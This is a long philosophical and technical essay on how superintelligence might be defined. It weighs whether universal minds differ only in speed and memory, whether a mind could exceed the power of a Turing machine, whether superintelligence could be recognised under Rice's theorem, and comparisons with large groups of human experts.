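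A correct proof that people could not understand would be stronger evidence for a new domain, but an unreadable manuscript is not enough. 24tv.ua relays an article by Melissa Lee, whose senior colleague found one of OpenAI's papers so unclear that he would have rejected it for a journal. The paper may be badly written or wrong. Better evidence would be a proof that Lean had accepted but that mathematicians still could not explain after years of work, even with the machine's help. They could check any line but would not know why the theorem was true.

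## The argument that universal minds differ only in speed and memory

People can follow, one step at a time, any procedure that a computer can carry out. Some writers have concluded that a machine might be faster than us or have more memory, but could not have a better kind of mind or think anything that people could never think. If these writers are right, Bostrom's quality superintelligence is only a speed superintelligence with a large memory.

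### The steps of the argument

1. A universal machine can carry out any computable procedure, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with unlimited paper and time can act as a universal machine.
3. A machine mind is a program running on a computer, and therefore a computable procedure.
4. A person could therefore carry out the same procedure and get the same results, only more slowly.
5. Anyone who can carry out a mind's procedure can understand whatever that mind understands.
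6. Machine minds can therefore surpass human minds only in speed and memory.

Turing proved the first step. He stated the second in a 1948 report, where he wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who follows strict rules is in effect a universal machine.

Yampolskiy bases the equivalence between people and universal machines on the Church–Turing thesis. Walsh had argued that human intelligence is nothing special, and Yampolskiy replied that some experts regard the human level as special because of this thesis, not out of vanity about their species. He added that people still dispute whether it can be proved. That dispute doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on the easy half of the equivalence, that a person can do what a Turing machine does. The disputed half is that a Turing machine can compute everything a person can.

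The third step covers any program on a digital computer, including a large neural network, which produces its answers by a very long series of multiplications and additions. If the program uses camera images or random numbers, the person needs a record of them. The step does not cover human brains, which might in theory do something that no computer can. According to *Will AI Succeed?*, no argument that they can has won general acceptance. If one did, it would show that people have an advantage over machines, so it would not support the claim that machines can be superior.

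The fourth step follows from the first three. The fifth does not follow from anything before it, and the conclusion depends on it.

### Egan, Deutsch and Bostrom

The best-known informal version comes from the Australian science-fiction writer Greg Egan. *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), a blog post, quotes his view that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning. Egan said he could program his 1988 Amiga 500 to do anything his 2008 iMac could do, "apart from responding to external events in real time", if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that something broadly similar was true of minds. Aliens with a billion-year head start might think faster and know more facts, but people with enough patience and "a very large notebook" could still understand whatever the aliens had to say.

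In Egan's example, aliens explain their ideas to people. He claims that people could understand those ideas, not just carry out the aliens' procedures, but he doesn't claim that people would have found the ideas themselves.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can create and understand any explanation that any mind could. He concludes that a mind could be superhuman only in speed and memory, and that people could use technology to match it in both. In his view, the claim that other minds could understand truths that ours cannot implies that the world is partly inexplicable, which is no better than believing in the supernatural.

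This comparison is unfair because someone who believes in cognitive closure thinks that an explanation exists and that a different mind could grasp it. A chimpanzee cannot understand why the moon has phases, but the phases are not supernatural. Deutsch would answer that people are universal explainers and chimpanzees are not, but that is the claim he needs to prove.

Bostrom discusses the argument in note 14 to the third chapter of his 2014 book. The note is attached to a sentence about problems that a quality superintelligence could solve but that a fast mind or a large group could not, in practice, solve directly. Bostrom grants that with unlimited time and memory, an average person could compute everything that any of the three forms of superintelligence could. He accepts the first four steps but not the conclusion, because he cares about what a mind achieves in practice.

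Bostrom adds that someone might conceivably train an especially gifted and docile chimpanzee to carry out the steps of a Turing machine. If so, anyone who accepts step 5 would have to conclude that chimpanzees also differ from us only in speed and memory, and that Egan's threshold does not separate the two species.

Drawing on the note, the 2014 reading group asked whether a quality superintelligence is any different from a radically faster human, if people can solve every computable problem by running a Turing machine very slowly.

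### Carrying out a procedure without understanding it

In 1952 Turing played chess against the computer scientist Alick Glennie by following a program he had written on paper. He took about half an hour to work out each move, and the program lost. The moves were only as good as the program, whatever Turing thought of them. If he had followed a modern chess program and had enough time, he would have beaten Glennie without becoming a better player himself.

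The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about language in 1980. He imagined sitting in a room with a rule book for answering written questions in Chinese by matching the shapes of the characters. His answers might convince a Chinese speaker outside that he knew the language, but he still wouldn't understand a word of it. Searle wanted to show that running a program is never enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the whole system, including the rule book and the notes, understands Chinese. Both sides agree that the man himself does not, which is enough to refute step 5 as it stands. If someone simulated a superintelligence on paper, any new understanding would belong to the simulation, and the person might have no idea what it was thinking about.

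A weaker version of step 5 is closer to what Egan had in mind. In this version, the person follows the steps and also learns what they are for, with the machine's help if necessary. According to this version, any difficult idea can be broken into pieces small enough for a person to understand.

Harald Striepe, a reader who commented on the interview, objected that understanding a complex relationship requires enough working memory to hold its parts in mind at once. Bostrom puts human working memory at no more than about four or five chunks of information. He also cites research finding that the difficulty of learning a category defined by a logical rule increases in proportion to the length of the shortest equivalent rule. People already struggle with rules of only three or four conditions, such as "red and square, or blue and round." A person with a checklist could apply a rule with 400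 conditions, but would be very unlikely to discover it from examples or see why it was true.

People partly get around this limit by naming complicated ideas and then thinking with the names. An engineer can use derivatives without going back to the definition each time. But naming helps only if the idea has a useful short summary. If a pattern has 400 separate conditions and no shorter description, a person who knows its name still has to look up the list. A mind that could hold all 400 in mind at once might recognise the pattern as easily as people recognise a face.

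Strictly speaking, this is only a difference in memory, so it is consistent with the argument's conclusion. But if memory has this much effect on what a mind can understand, two minds that differ only in speed and memory could differ in almost everything Bostrom meant by quality.

### Can people learn anything?

A machine can be universal in Turing's sense without being able to learn. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, therefore uses "universality" to mean a level of ability at which a learning system can improve itself without limit. If people are universal in this sense, step 5 becomes much more plausible, because they could eventually learn whatever a better mind knew.

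Hall first presents the case against. Every animal we know of can form only a limited range of concepts, and the same may be true of people. Learning programs up to that time had improved for a while and then stopped. A more theoretical reason is that any learning system needs a bias, a tendency to consider some explanations before others. A strong bias makes learning faster but narrows what the system can learn.

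In support of universality, Hall reports that many people feel no fixed limit to what they could learn with enough time, as if they were "slow Turing machines with short tapes". He also argues that humans differ so much from their closest evolutionary relatives that the difference needs a special explanation, which an unlimited ability to learn would provide. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, yet their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years.

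Hall is most convinced by an argument about science. Individual scientists forget, age and die, but he sees no limit to what the scientific community can learn in the long run. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can also build one that imitates the whole community.

This is good evidence that human learning can go a very long way, but it does not show that learning has no limit, because a community approaching a limit might notice only that progress was becoming harder. It is also unclear which people the argument covers. Hall suggests that the average person may be just below the universal level. As support, he claims that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140 and that this agrees with the roughly 1% of people who become scientists or engineers. On the usual scale, only about 0.4% of people have an IQ that high, so the figures don't match well.

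A similar dispute broke out in public in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, and that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat, but wrote that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and the large models behind current AI as "approximate Turing Machines".

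Hassabis's claim is stronger than anything Turing proved. A universal machine can run any program it is given, but it can't necessarily work out the right program from data. A laptop, for example, can't learn from data without suitable software.

LeCun's main example doesn't settle the matter either, because it is consistent with the universality argument. He said that people are terrible at chess because they can't search the tree of possible moves quickly enough and don't have enough memory to track it, which are limits of speed and memory. His scrambled optic nerve is a better counterexample, because it concerns what the visual cortex can learn. Hassabis answered the chess example by saying it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. These inventions show that human ability is very broad, but it could still have limits.

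Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* quotes LeCun as saying in February 2026 that people think they are general because they can only imagine problems they can understand. This weakens Hall's argument from the feeling that we could learn anything. People would have that feeling whether or not there were ideas they could never have, because they would not notice the missing ones. Hall acknowledged a similar objection but thought people could often get around such limits, as they do with four-dimensional shapes.

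### Finding the right procedure

A monkey given an extremely fast universal computer may know that it wants bananas, but it doesn't know how to write a program to help it get them. The computer's power is useless until somebody works out which procedure to run. A person would do better than the monkey, but would face the same difficulty with a disease that nobody understands.

A reader of Egan's interview gave a more familiar example. The chess program Rybka is rated about 400 points higher than Chessmaster on the same hardware, so the difference must come from the software. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10⁻¹), or about 91%, per game.

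Defenders of the universality argument can reply that a person can also find a procedure by following rules. If a theorem has a formal proof, a person could write out every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and check whether each one is a proof of the theorem. This search requires no insight and would eventually succeed. The reply is correct in principle, but an alphabet of 64 symbols gives 64¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁰⁶, strings of 1,000 symbols, which is far more than anyone could check. A mathematician who finds a proof in an afternoon has used a different method, rather than searching the same list faster.

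It also works only if there is a mechanical way to recognise a correct answer. A list of all possible texts would contain Einstein's 1915 papers on general relativity, along with an enormous number of wrong theories, and no one could pick out the right one by following a rule book. In February 2026, Hassabis proposed testing this ability by training an AI model only on knowledge from before a 1911 cut-off and seeing whether it arrived at general relativity, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*. He thinks coming up with the right question and hypothesis is much harder than solving someone else's conjecture.

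As with proofs, people can understand theories that they would never have found. Physics students learn relativity from textbooks, though Hall mentions the common belief that ordinary people could not have discovered what Newton and Einstein did, however long they took. Egan's claim about the aliens could therefore be true even if people would never have discovered anything the aliens knew.

### The time it would take

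Suppose a machine needs 10¹⁵ steps to answer a question. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ steps per second answers in one second, while a person who performs one step per second without sleeping needs 32 million years.

Large language models need about this much computation. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. With 10¹⁵ operations, it could write about 5,000 tokens, which is less than 4,000 words. A person doing one operation per second by hand would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. The size of Egan's notebook is a smaller problem, because at 5,000 numbers per page the parameters would fill 20 million pages, which would fit in a large library.

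A billion people sharing the work could finish the 10¹⁵ steps in about 12 days without any of them needing to know what the question was. This assumes they work around the clock and lose no time passing numbers to each other.

Step 4 is only the claim that the person would be slower, so none of this contradicts it. But people who hear that machines can surpass us only in speed and memory may be wrongly reassured that machines cannot surpass us by much. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner is dangerous because he has ideas much sooner than his guards, even though they could have had the same ideas.

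### Problems that do not wait

Egan's exception for events in real time covers much of what minds do. A Turing machine receives its whole input at the start and has no deadline, whereas people and machines usually have to act while the world around them changes.

The software in a self-driving car might perform a billion operations on each camera image. Someone doing the same work by hand, at one operation per second, would take about 32 years. A mathematical proof would still be valid after that delay, but a decision to brake would come too late to prevent a crash.

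A further problem arises when the machine's actions affect what happens next. In a negotiation, each offer depends on the answer to the previous one. A person simulating a skilled machine negotiator would take so long to work out the first answer that the other side would have left. The person could reproduce the machine's side of a recorded negotiation, but could not conduct a new one. For such tasks, step 4 is true only if the rest of the world is paused during the simulation.

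### Faster machines and better methods

Unlike a faster machine, a better method can make almost no difference to small problems and an enormous difference to large ones. For example, sorting a list of n items by simply comparing each item with every other takes about n² steps, while better methods take about n × log₂ n.

| Items in the list | Simple method | Better method | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
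| 10 | 100 steps | 33 steps | 3 times |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 times |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 30 billion | 33 million times |

At a billion steps per second, the simple method takes 32 years to sort a billion items and the better one takes 30 seconds. Someone who saw only the results would say that sorting a list that long had suddenly become possible.

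*Superintelligence 5* suggests thinking of a separate curve for each task and each kind of improvement, showing how performance rises with that improvement. It also notes that nobody knows what it would mean to multiply a mind's quality by a particular number. The sorting example suggests a way to compare two minds without such a number. Testers could time both minds on the same kind of problem in several sizes. If one is ten times faster at every size, the difference is probably speed, but if that ratio grows with the size of the problem, the faster mind is probably using a better method.

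The test is not conclusive, because a shortage of memory can have a similar effect. A computer may slow down abruptly once a problem no longer fits in its memory. But the test does answer the reading group's question. Two universal minds can differ in a way that a uniform increase in speed would not reproduce, even though each could eventually solve anything the other can.

Egan could reply that the slower mind can adopt the better method as soon as someone explains it. This is true of sorting, which students learn in an hour. It is less clearly true of a neural network with 100 billion parameters, because the parameters are its method, and there may be no short explanation of how they produce good answers.

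### Mistakes

People make mistakes, and one mistake can ruin a long calculation. If someone gets each step right 95% of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This seems to show that people cannot act as universal machines.

They can, if they check their work as they go. Suppose the person does every step three times and accepts the result that appears at least twice. The accepted result is then correct with a probability of at least

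0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.99275

and the chance of getting all 100 steps right rises to 48%. More repetitions help further.

| Attempts at each step | Chance that the step is right | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 48% |
| 5 | 99.88% | 89% |

The voting has to take place at every step. Comparing only the final answers of three complete calculations would achieve little, since each answer would almost certainly be wrong.

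Very long calculations need few extra repetitions. With 43 attempts at each step, the chance of accepting a wrong result at a given step is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸, so a calculation with 10¹⁵ steps would succeed about 99% of the time. It would take 43 times as long, or about 1.4 billion years instead of 32 million.

These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the person never miscounts the votes. The first assumption is often false. Someone who wrongly remembers that 7 × 8 is 54 will make the same mistake on every attempt, so repetition won't reveal it, though a second person or a different method might. The second assumption matters less, because the mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that a system can compute reliably even if all its parts, including those that take the votes, sometimes fail, provided they fail rarely enough. Human error therefore adds work to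 the calculation but does not refute step 2.

### Weather and other universal systems

If universality were enough to make two minds equals, many things would be our equals, including Egan's Amiga, which is universal even when it runs only a simple game. Another reader of his interview objected that earthworms also have neurons and sensors, so by the same argument they should in theory be able to understand us. That comparison is weaker, because having similar parts does not make an earthworm's brain universal.

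The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram makes the much broader claim that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other process. He calls this the principle of computational equivalence. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he imagines a spacecraft that exchanges signals with swirling patterns on another planet. The patterns respond to each signal much as a person or a computer on Earth might. He argues that their computations are as sophisticated as anything in our brains or technology, and that the same is true of the weather.

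This is a problem for the universality argument. If the weather's computations are as sophisticated as Einstein's, and only speed and memory can make one mind better than another, then a thunderstorm is Einstein's equal or perhaps his superior. Wolfram is willing to call the weather an "alien intelligence", but he adds that there is no obvious way to attribute human purposes and intentions to it. Anyone who denies that a thunderstorm is as intelligent as Einstein has to say what it lacks, such as goals, knowledge or the ability to explain things. Universal systems can differ in all of these, so speed and memory are not the only differences that matter.

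The principle is a hypothesis. Mathematicians have proved that some very simple systems are universal, but nobody has proved that the weather is. The objection doesn't depend on the principle, though, because the Amiga is universal and entirely unintelligent.

Deutsch has the best defence because he claims that people are universal explainers, not merely universal computers. Neither the weather nor an Amiga running a simple game explains anything, so his argument does not imply that they are our equals. But this defence depends on the claim that people can understand every explanation, which the universality of computers does not establish.

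Wolfram's own account leaves room for doubt about this argument. He thinks any two sophisticated computations can in principle be translated into each other, but he regards it as an open question how far an observer can follow such a translation and still remain the same observer. The human idea of excitement might make sense to a dog, but it is unclear what excitement could mean for the weather. A superintelligence might be closer to us than the weather is, particularly if it had learned from human writing. If its ideas were still too distant, people might have to change their memory and concepts so much to understand them that they would no longer have ordinary human minds.

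## Superintelligence as power beyond a Turing machine

All universal machines can compute the same functions, even if they differ in speed or method. To have more computing power than a universal machine in the strict sense, a mind would have to solve problems that no Turing machine can solve, which computer scientists call hypercomputation. Hutter's AIXI would need hypercomputation, because no Turing machine can compute all of its choices. A definition of superintelligence based on hypercomputation could be exact, because mathematicians have already sorted unsolvable problems into levels.

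### The lowest levels of the arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies questions by the pattern of "there is" and "for every" needed to state them. A computer can always settle questions below the hierarchy's first unsolvable level, such as whether a program stops within 1,000 steps.

| Level | Question about a program | The same question written out |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Does it stop within 1,000 steps? | no "there is" or "for every" needed |
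| Σ₁ (sigma-one) | Does it ever stop? | Is there a number of steps after which it has stopped? |
| Σ₂ (sigma-two) | Does it stop on only finitely many inputs? | Is there a number b such that, for every input above b and every number of steps, it is still running? |

Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it will ever stop, because nobody has proved or disproved Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists. Anyone who runs the program will eventually find out if it stops, but if it never does, they could wait for ever without learning the answer. In general, a Turing machine can confirm a "yes" to any Σ₁ question, but has no general way to confirm a "no".

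An example for the Σ₂ question is a program that takes a number n, stops if 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime, and otherwise runs for ever. It stops for n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Nobody has found a larger n for which it stops, or proved that it stops for only finitely many n.

A hypothetical device called an oracle could correctly answer every question about whether a program stops. Its owner could settle Goldbach's conjecture at once. For the Σ₂ question, the owner could write a search program that tries all inputs above 10 side by side and stops as soon as the original program stops on one of them. If the oracle answers that the search will never stop, the original program stops on only finitely many inputs. Otherwise the owner repeats the question for inputs above 11, then 12, and so on. If the original program stops on infinitely many inputs, this process never ends. The owner can therefore confirm a "yes"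 to the Σ₂ question but not a "no", even with the oracle. A stronger oracle could answer every Σ₂ question, but its owner would have the same difficulty with questions one level higher, and the hierarchy has infinitely many levels.

### Wiedermann's hierarchy of minds

In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used this hierarchy to argue that superintelligence is impossible. He began with a brain or computer of fixed size. It can be in only finitely many configurations, so it is weaker than a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape. Citing the physicist Seth Lloyd, he put the memory limit for a kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume at about 10³¹ bits.

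But minds also learn, grow and evolve. Wiedermann modelled this as an infinite sequence of finite machines that receive inputs and respond to them. Each machine eventually gives way to one that keeps some of its states, so information passes from one generation to the next. The whole sequence need not be one that a program could generate, because changes may come from outside, for example through natural selection.

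Wiedermann and his colleague Jan van Leeuwen had shown that these sequences have the same power as an interactive Turing machine with "advice". Advice is extra information that may depend on how many symbols the machine has read, but not on which ones. With the right advice, the machine could solve the halting problem. For each length n, the advice would be the program of that length that runs longest before stopping. The machine would run this program alongside the program being tested. If the tested program is still running when the other stops, it will never stop.

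With more advice, a system can solve more problems. Wiedermann concluded that there are infinite hierarchies of minds, in which each mind is more powerful than the one below, and that human-level intelligence reaches no higher than Σ₂. He cited the physicist Roger Penrose, who suggested that people might be able to decide statements of the Σ₂ form. He also described a machine that may change its answer. Its states are red or green, and its answer is "yes" if it eventually stays green. That condition has the same form as the Σ₂ question above: there is a time such that, at every later time, the machine is green.

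A superintelligence would then be a mind above the human level, able to solve problems that people cannot solve even in principle. Wiedermann argued that faster computers would not produce one, and used the busy beaver problem as an example. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with k states and two symbols can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. For k from 1 to 5, the answers are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. For k = 6, mathematicians knew by 2012 that the answer was above 10²⁸⁷⁹. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second and doubles its speed every year would need about 9,500 years to become fast enough to complete 10²⁸⁷⁹ steps within a year. As k increases, the answers eventually outgrow every function that a Turing machine can compute, so no computable growth in speed can keep up.

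Wiedermann expected machines to solve the same problems as people, but much faster and more reliably. Under Bostrom's definition, a large enough difference in speed would already make them speed superintelligences.

### Finite minds and infinite sequences

This argument's weakest point is that any finite set of yes-or-no questions is computable. There are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits. Each either stops or doesn't, so a correct list of answers exists, and some ordinary program contains that list. Nobody knows how to write that program, but the questions are computable as long as it exists. The hierarchy can therefore separate two minds only if they answer infinitely many questions, and by any future date humanity and all its machines will have answered only finitely many.

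Wiedermann himself warned against a similar mistake. A Turing machine can model a bacterium, he wrote, but the bacterium does not have the power of a Turing machine, because its memory is limited. By the same reasoning, an infinite sequence of machines may be a good model of cognition, but no actual person or computer has its power. His claim could still be true of a civilisation that grows for ever, but it would not help anyone decide whether a particular machine is superintelligent.

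The advice is also a problem. Wiedermann acknowledged that his proof shows only that the necessary information exists, and that there is no known realistic way to obtain it. Being uncomputable isn't enough to make the information useful. Almost certainly, no program could generate the sequence produced by an endless series of coin tosses, but *Computing over the Reals* explains that a coin cannot be used to compute a hard function because its results are not robust, meaning that tossing it again gives a different sequence.

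The reasons for placing people at Σ₂ are also weak. A very short program can display "no" while another program runs and switch to "yes" if that program stops. Its final answer is always correct, but someone who sees "no" can never tell whether it is final. If being right eventually were enough, this program would have solved the halting problem without any intelligence.

Raw speed is also not the only way to make progress on busy beavers. Researchers found a pattern in the behaviour of one six-state machine and used it to calculate that the machine would take 10²⁸⁷⁹ steps, without running it for that long. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that no five-state machine that stops can run for more than 47,176,870 steps. A better mind might get further with such methods than people can.

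Even so, every mind that reasons from fixed axioms is limited in what it can prove. Researchers have built a Turing machine with 748 states that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs for ever, but a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel implies that no one can prove this from those axioms. A superintelligence could adopt stronger axioms, as people can, but there would be another machine whose behaviour it could not determine from them.

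### Bringsjord's objection

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers defended a version of Good's intelligence explosion, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines that starts with one as intelligent as people. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, objected in 2012 that machines at the Turing level cannot produce a machine above that level.

If program A writes program B, a Turing machine can run A to get B and then run B, so B cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. The same argument applies to any number of generations of programs.

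The argument is less clear for hardware, because a blueprint is a finite text and an ordinary program can print any finite text. If the laws of physics allowed a hypercomputer, a machine at the Turing level might design one for engineers to build. Bringsjord's conclusion therefore also depends on whether physics rules out such a machine.

The objection counts against an intelligence explosion only if "more intelligent" means higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. Each machine could think faster than the last and use better methods while remaining at the Turing level. Bringsjord sets a higher standard because he holds that human minds are themselves hypercomputers, as he and Michael Zenzen argued in *Superminds* (2003). If so, no Turing-level machine could match people at everything, and Chalmers's sequence could not begin with such a machine.

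One of Bringsjord's arguments for this view uses the busy beaver problem. In a 2006 paper, he and his colleagues proposed that if people can find the answer for k states, they will eventually find it for k + 1. People would then be more powerful than any Turing machine, because no Turing machine can find the answer for every k. The 2024 proof for five states fits the prediction, but it relied heavily on computers, and one more answer is weak evidence about all larger numbers of states. The 748-state machine is a reason for doubt, because to find the answer for 748 states, people would have to determine whether that machine stops.

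*Will AI Succeed?*, written as one side of a planned debate with Bringsjord, holds that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is uncomputable. The busy beaver argument is too weak for this because its main premise is a prediction about what mathematicians will achieve.

Even if Bringsjord is right that people hypercompute, they may not stay ahead of machines. The brain would presumably hypercompute by some physical process, which engineers might be able to copy. Chalmers pointed out that his own argument does not require the machine to be an ordinary computer.

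In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), Bringsjord also argues that working out which process to run is harder than building fast hardware. That would make superintelligence harder to build, but not impossible.

### Could a physical machine do it?

*Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* distinguishes the Church–Turing thesis, which is about definite procedures, from the physical Church–Turing thesis, which claims that no physical system can compute more than a Turing machine can. The physical thesis could be false even if the original is true. Ord's *Hypercomputation* (2002) emphasises that proving a function "uncomputable" shows only that no Turing machine can compute it. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) reports that some supporters of hypercomputation think only empirical research can determine what physical systems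 can compute.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that current physics supports the physical thesis. As far as anyone knows, everything in the universe obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and a Turing machine can simulate any quantum computer, so a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical system can. Fox acknowledges that physicists still lack a complete theory, particularly of quantum gravity.

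A Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer using only arithmetic. A list of 2ⁿ numbers describes the state of a quantum computer with n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Each operation multiplies the list by a matrix, a table of numbers. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (2011) notes that one could do this with pen and paper, though very inefficiently. For 300 qubits, the list has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer may therefore make some problems feasible, such as factoring very large numbers, but it does not make any new problem computable.

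Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, give two further reasons why quantum computers cannot hypercompute. A finite space can store only a limited amount of information, and only part of the information in a quantum state is accessible. For example, measuring 300 qubits yields just 300 bits, however many numbers it takes to describe their state. They also conclude that quantum technology offers no clear path to superintelligence. That conclusion does not follow from its inability to hypercompute, because a machine could meet Good's or Bostrom's definition without hypercomputing.

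Quantum theory alone does not rule out hypercomputation. The 2011 paper notes that the theory's equations permit processes that no Turing machine could simulate. For example, a device might rotate a particle by an angle whose digits encode the answers to all halting questions. But someone would have to set the angle with infinite precision and then read off as many digits as they needed. The logician Robin Gandy had derived a version of the physical thesis from assumptions about nature, including limits on how densely information can be stored and how fast it can travel. The 2011 paper applies his approach to quantum theory.

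In 2003 the physicist Tien Kieu proposed a quantum method for Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a way to tell whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. No Turing machine can do this for every equation. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) cites Kieu's proposal and a later paper by Smith that gives three counterexamples to it.

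Wiedermann thought black holes offered perhaps the only promising route in theory. In some solutions to Einstein's equations, an observer who falls into a rotating black hole can receive signals from the entire infinite future of the world outside within a finite time. A computer outside could run a program with no time limit and send a signal if the program stopped. An observer who had received no signal by the end of that finite time would know that the program never stops. But the computer would need unlimited memory and energy, the black hole would have to last for ever, and the observer could not return with the answer.

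A hypercomputer would also be hard to recognise. Suppose a company sells a box that it claims can answer every halting question. A customer can check a "yes" by running the program until it stops, but can check a "no" only by finding a proof. However many correct answers the box gives, an ordinary program could have given the same finite list, so the customer would need a well-tested physical theory of how the box works. Ord acknowledges that nature might also contain processes that no Turing machine can simulate but that nobody can use to compute a particular function.

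### Which programs are superintelligent?

If hypercomputation is physically impossible, a Turing machine could run any program that a superintelligent machine runs. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a superintelligence would contain a universal program, but an ordinary computer contains one too, so this property does not distinguish superintelligent programs from others. There may be no general procedure for deciding which programs are superintelligent.

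Fox starts with Good's definition and considers the set of all Turing machines that satisfy it. Rice's theorem (1953) appears to show that no program can correctly decide, for every machine, whether it belongs to this set. The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on what a program outputs for each input.

The proof turns a program that recognises superintelligence into one that solves the halting problem. Suppose S is a superintelligent program. To find out whether another program, P, ever stops, someone could write a third program, Q, which first runs P and then behaves exactly like S. If P stops, Q gives the same answers as S and is superintelligent. If P never stops, Q never answers anything, so it is not superintelligent. A program that could always recognise superintelligence could therefore determine whether P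 stops, but Turing proved that no program can do this for every P.

Fox says that Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to conclude that no general procedure can determine whether a machine is intelligent. He replies that speed is probably part of intelligence. He suggests that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer every question, however good the answers were. He thinks a time limit is even more likely to apply to superintelligence, because Good's definition includes all intellectual activities, and some of these require speed. In bullet chess, for example, players have at most a few minutes for the whole game.

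With a time limit, the proof no longer works. If P stops after a billion years, Q gives the same answers as S but far too late to count as superintelligent, so learning that Q is not superintelligent would not show whether P ever stops. More generally, two programs can give identical answers while only one is fast enough, so the property no longer depends on outputs alone and Rice's theorem does not apply.

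Fox considers the existence of a general procedure an open question until someone defines superintelligence more precisely. A time limit alone does not make the property decidable. Suppose a program must answer every question of length n within n² steps. For any program P, one could write a second program that runs P for a number of steps that grows slowly with n, and exceeds the limit if P has stopped by then. The second program meets the limit for every n only if P never stops. No general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program stops, so none can check whether programs meet the limit.

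Whether a program is superintelligent becomes decidable if the definition is a finite examination with a fixed time for each question. An examiner could run any program on 10,000 questions, allow an hour for each, and finish within 14 months, even if the program gave no answers. But a program might pass because it had stored the answers, so the result would not show how it performs on other questions.

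Rice's theorem also allows judgements about particular machines. No procedure can decide for every program whether it stops, yet programmers often prove that a particular one does. Similarly, a program that prints one word and stops is clearly not superintelligent. Fox adds that developers choose what goes into their programs, so they do not have to assess arbitrary machines and could in theory design programs that are easier to analyse. He warns that current AI development may be moving in the opposite direction, because many of the most capable systems are neural networks that even their developers understand poorly.

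## Outperforming large groups of experts in less time

A time limit makes superintelligence easier to test for, but someone still has to decide how much work the machine must finish in that time. Several definitions set the amount by comparison with human effort, such as the work of a given number of experts over a given number of years. This combines the range of tasks, their difficulty and the time allowed in a single comparison.

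### Companies and states as collective minds

Bostrom's collective superintelligence gets its ability from many smaller intellects working together. According to *Superintelligence 5*, it can improve by adding members or organising them better.

The same notes mention companies, governments and academic fields as possible collective intelligences. None of them can already be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, because a collective superintelligence must far outperform any existing cognitive system, and no system can outperform itself. But Bostrom observed that the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, and that humanity might already be approaching collective superintelligence by the standards of that time.

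Organisations are also slow. The notes give the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can step in within seconds, but so could anyone else, and the company does no new thinking in that time. It did its thinking over the months or years it spent setting up the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. The company was probably much smarter than one person at designing them, but it cannot think that well in the few seconds before the thief leaves.

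### The threshold in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues set their threshold for artificial superintelligence above anything a human organisation can do, although they call such organisations "superintelligent" in passing. The system must do at least the following.

| Part of the comparison | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The people | tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts |
| Their time | ten years on a single problem or task |
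| Their tools | the technology, textbooks and other cultural products available in 2010 |
| The result | the system reliably outperforms them |
| The system's time | less than theirs, "say by a factor of 10 or more" |
| The range | virtually all tasks and domains of human activity |

The human group is hypothetical and organises itself as well as possible. If one brilliant member or a small team would do better than the whole group, the system has to beat that person or team. An example of a large group effort is the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest particle accelerator, which more than 10,000 scientists and engineers built over about ten years.

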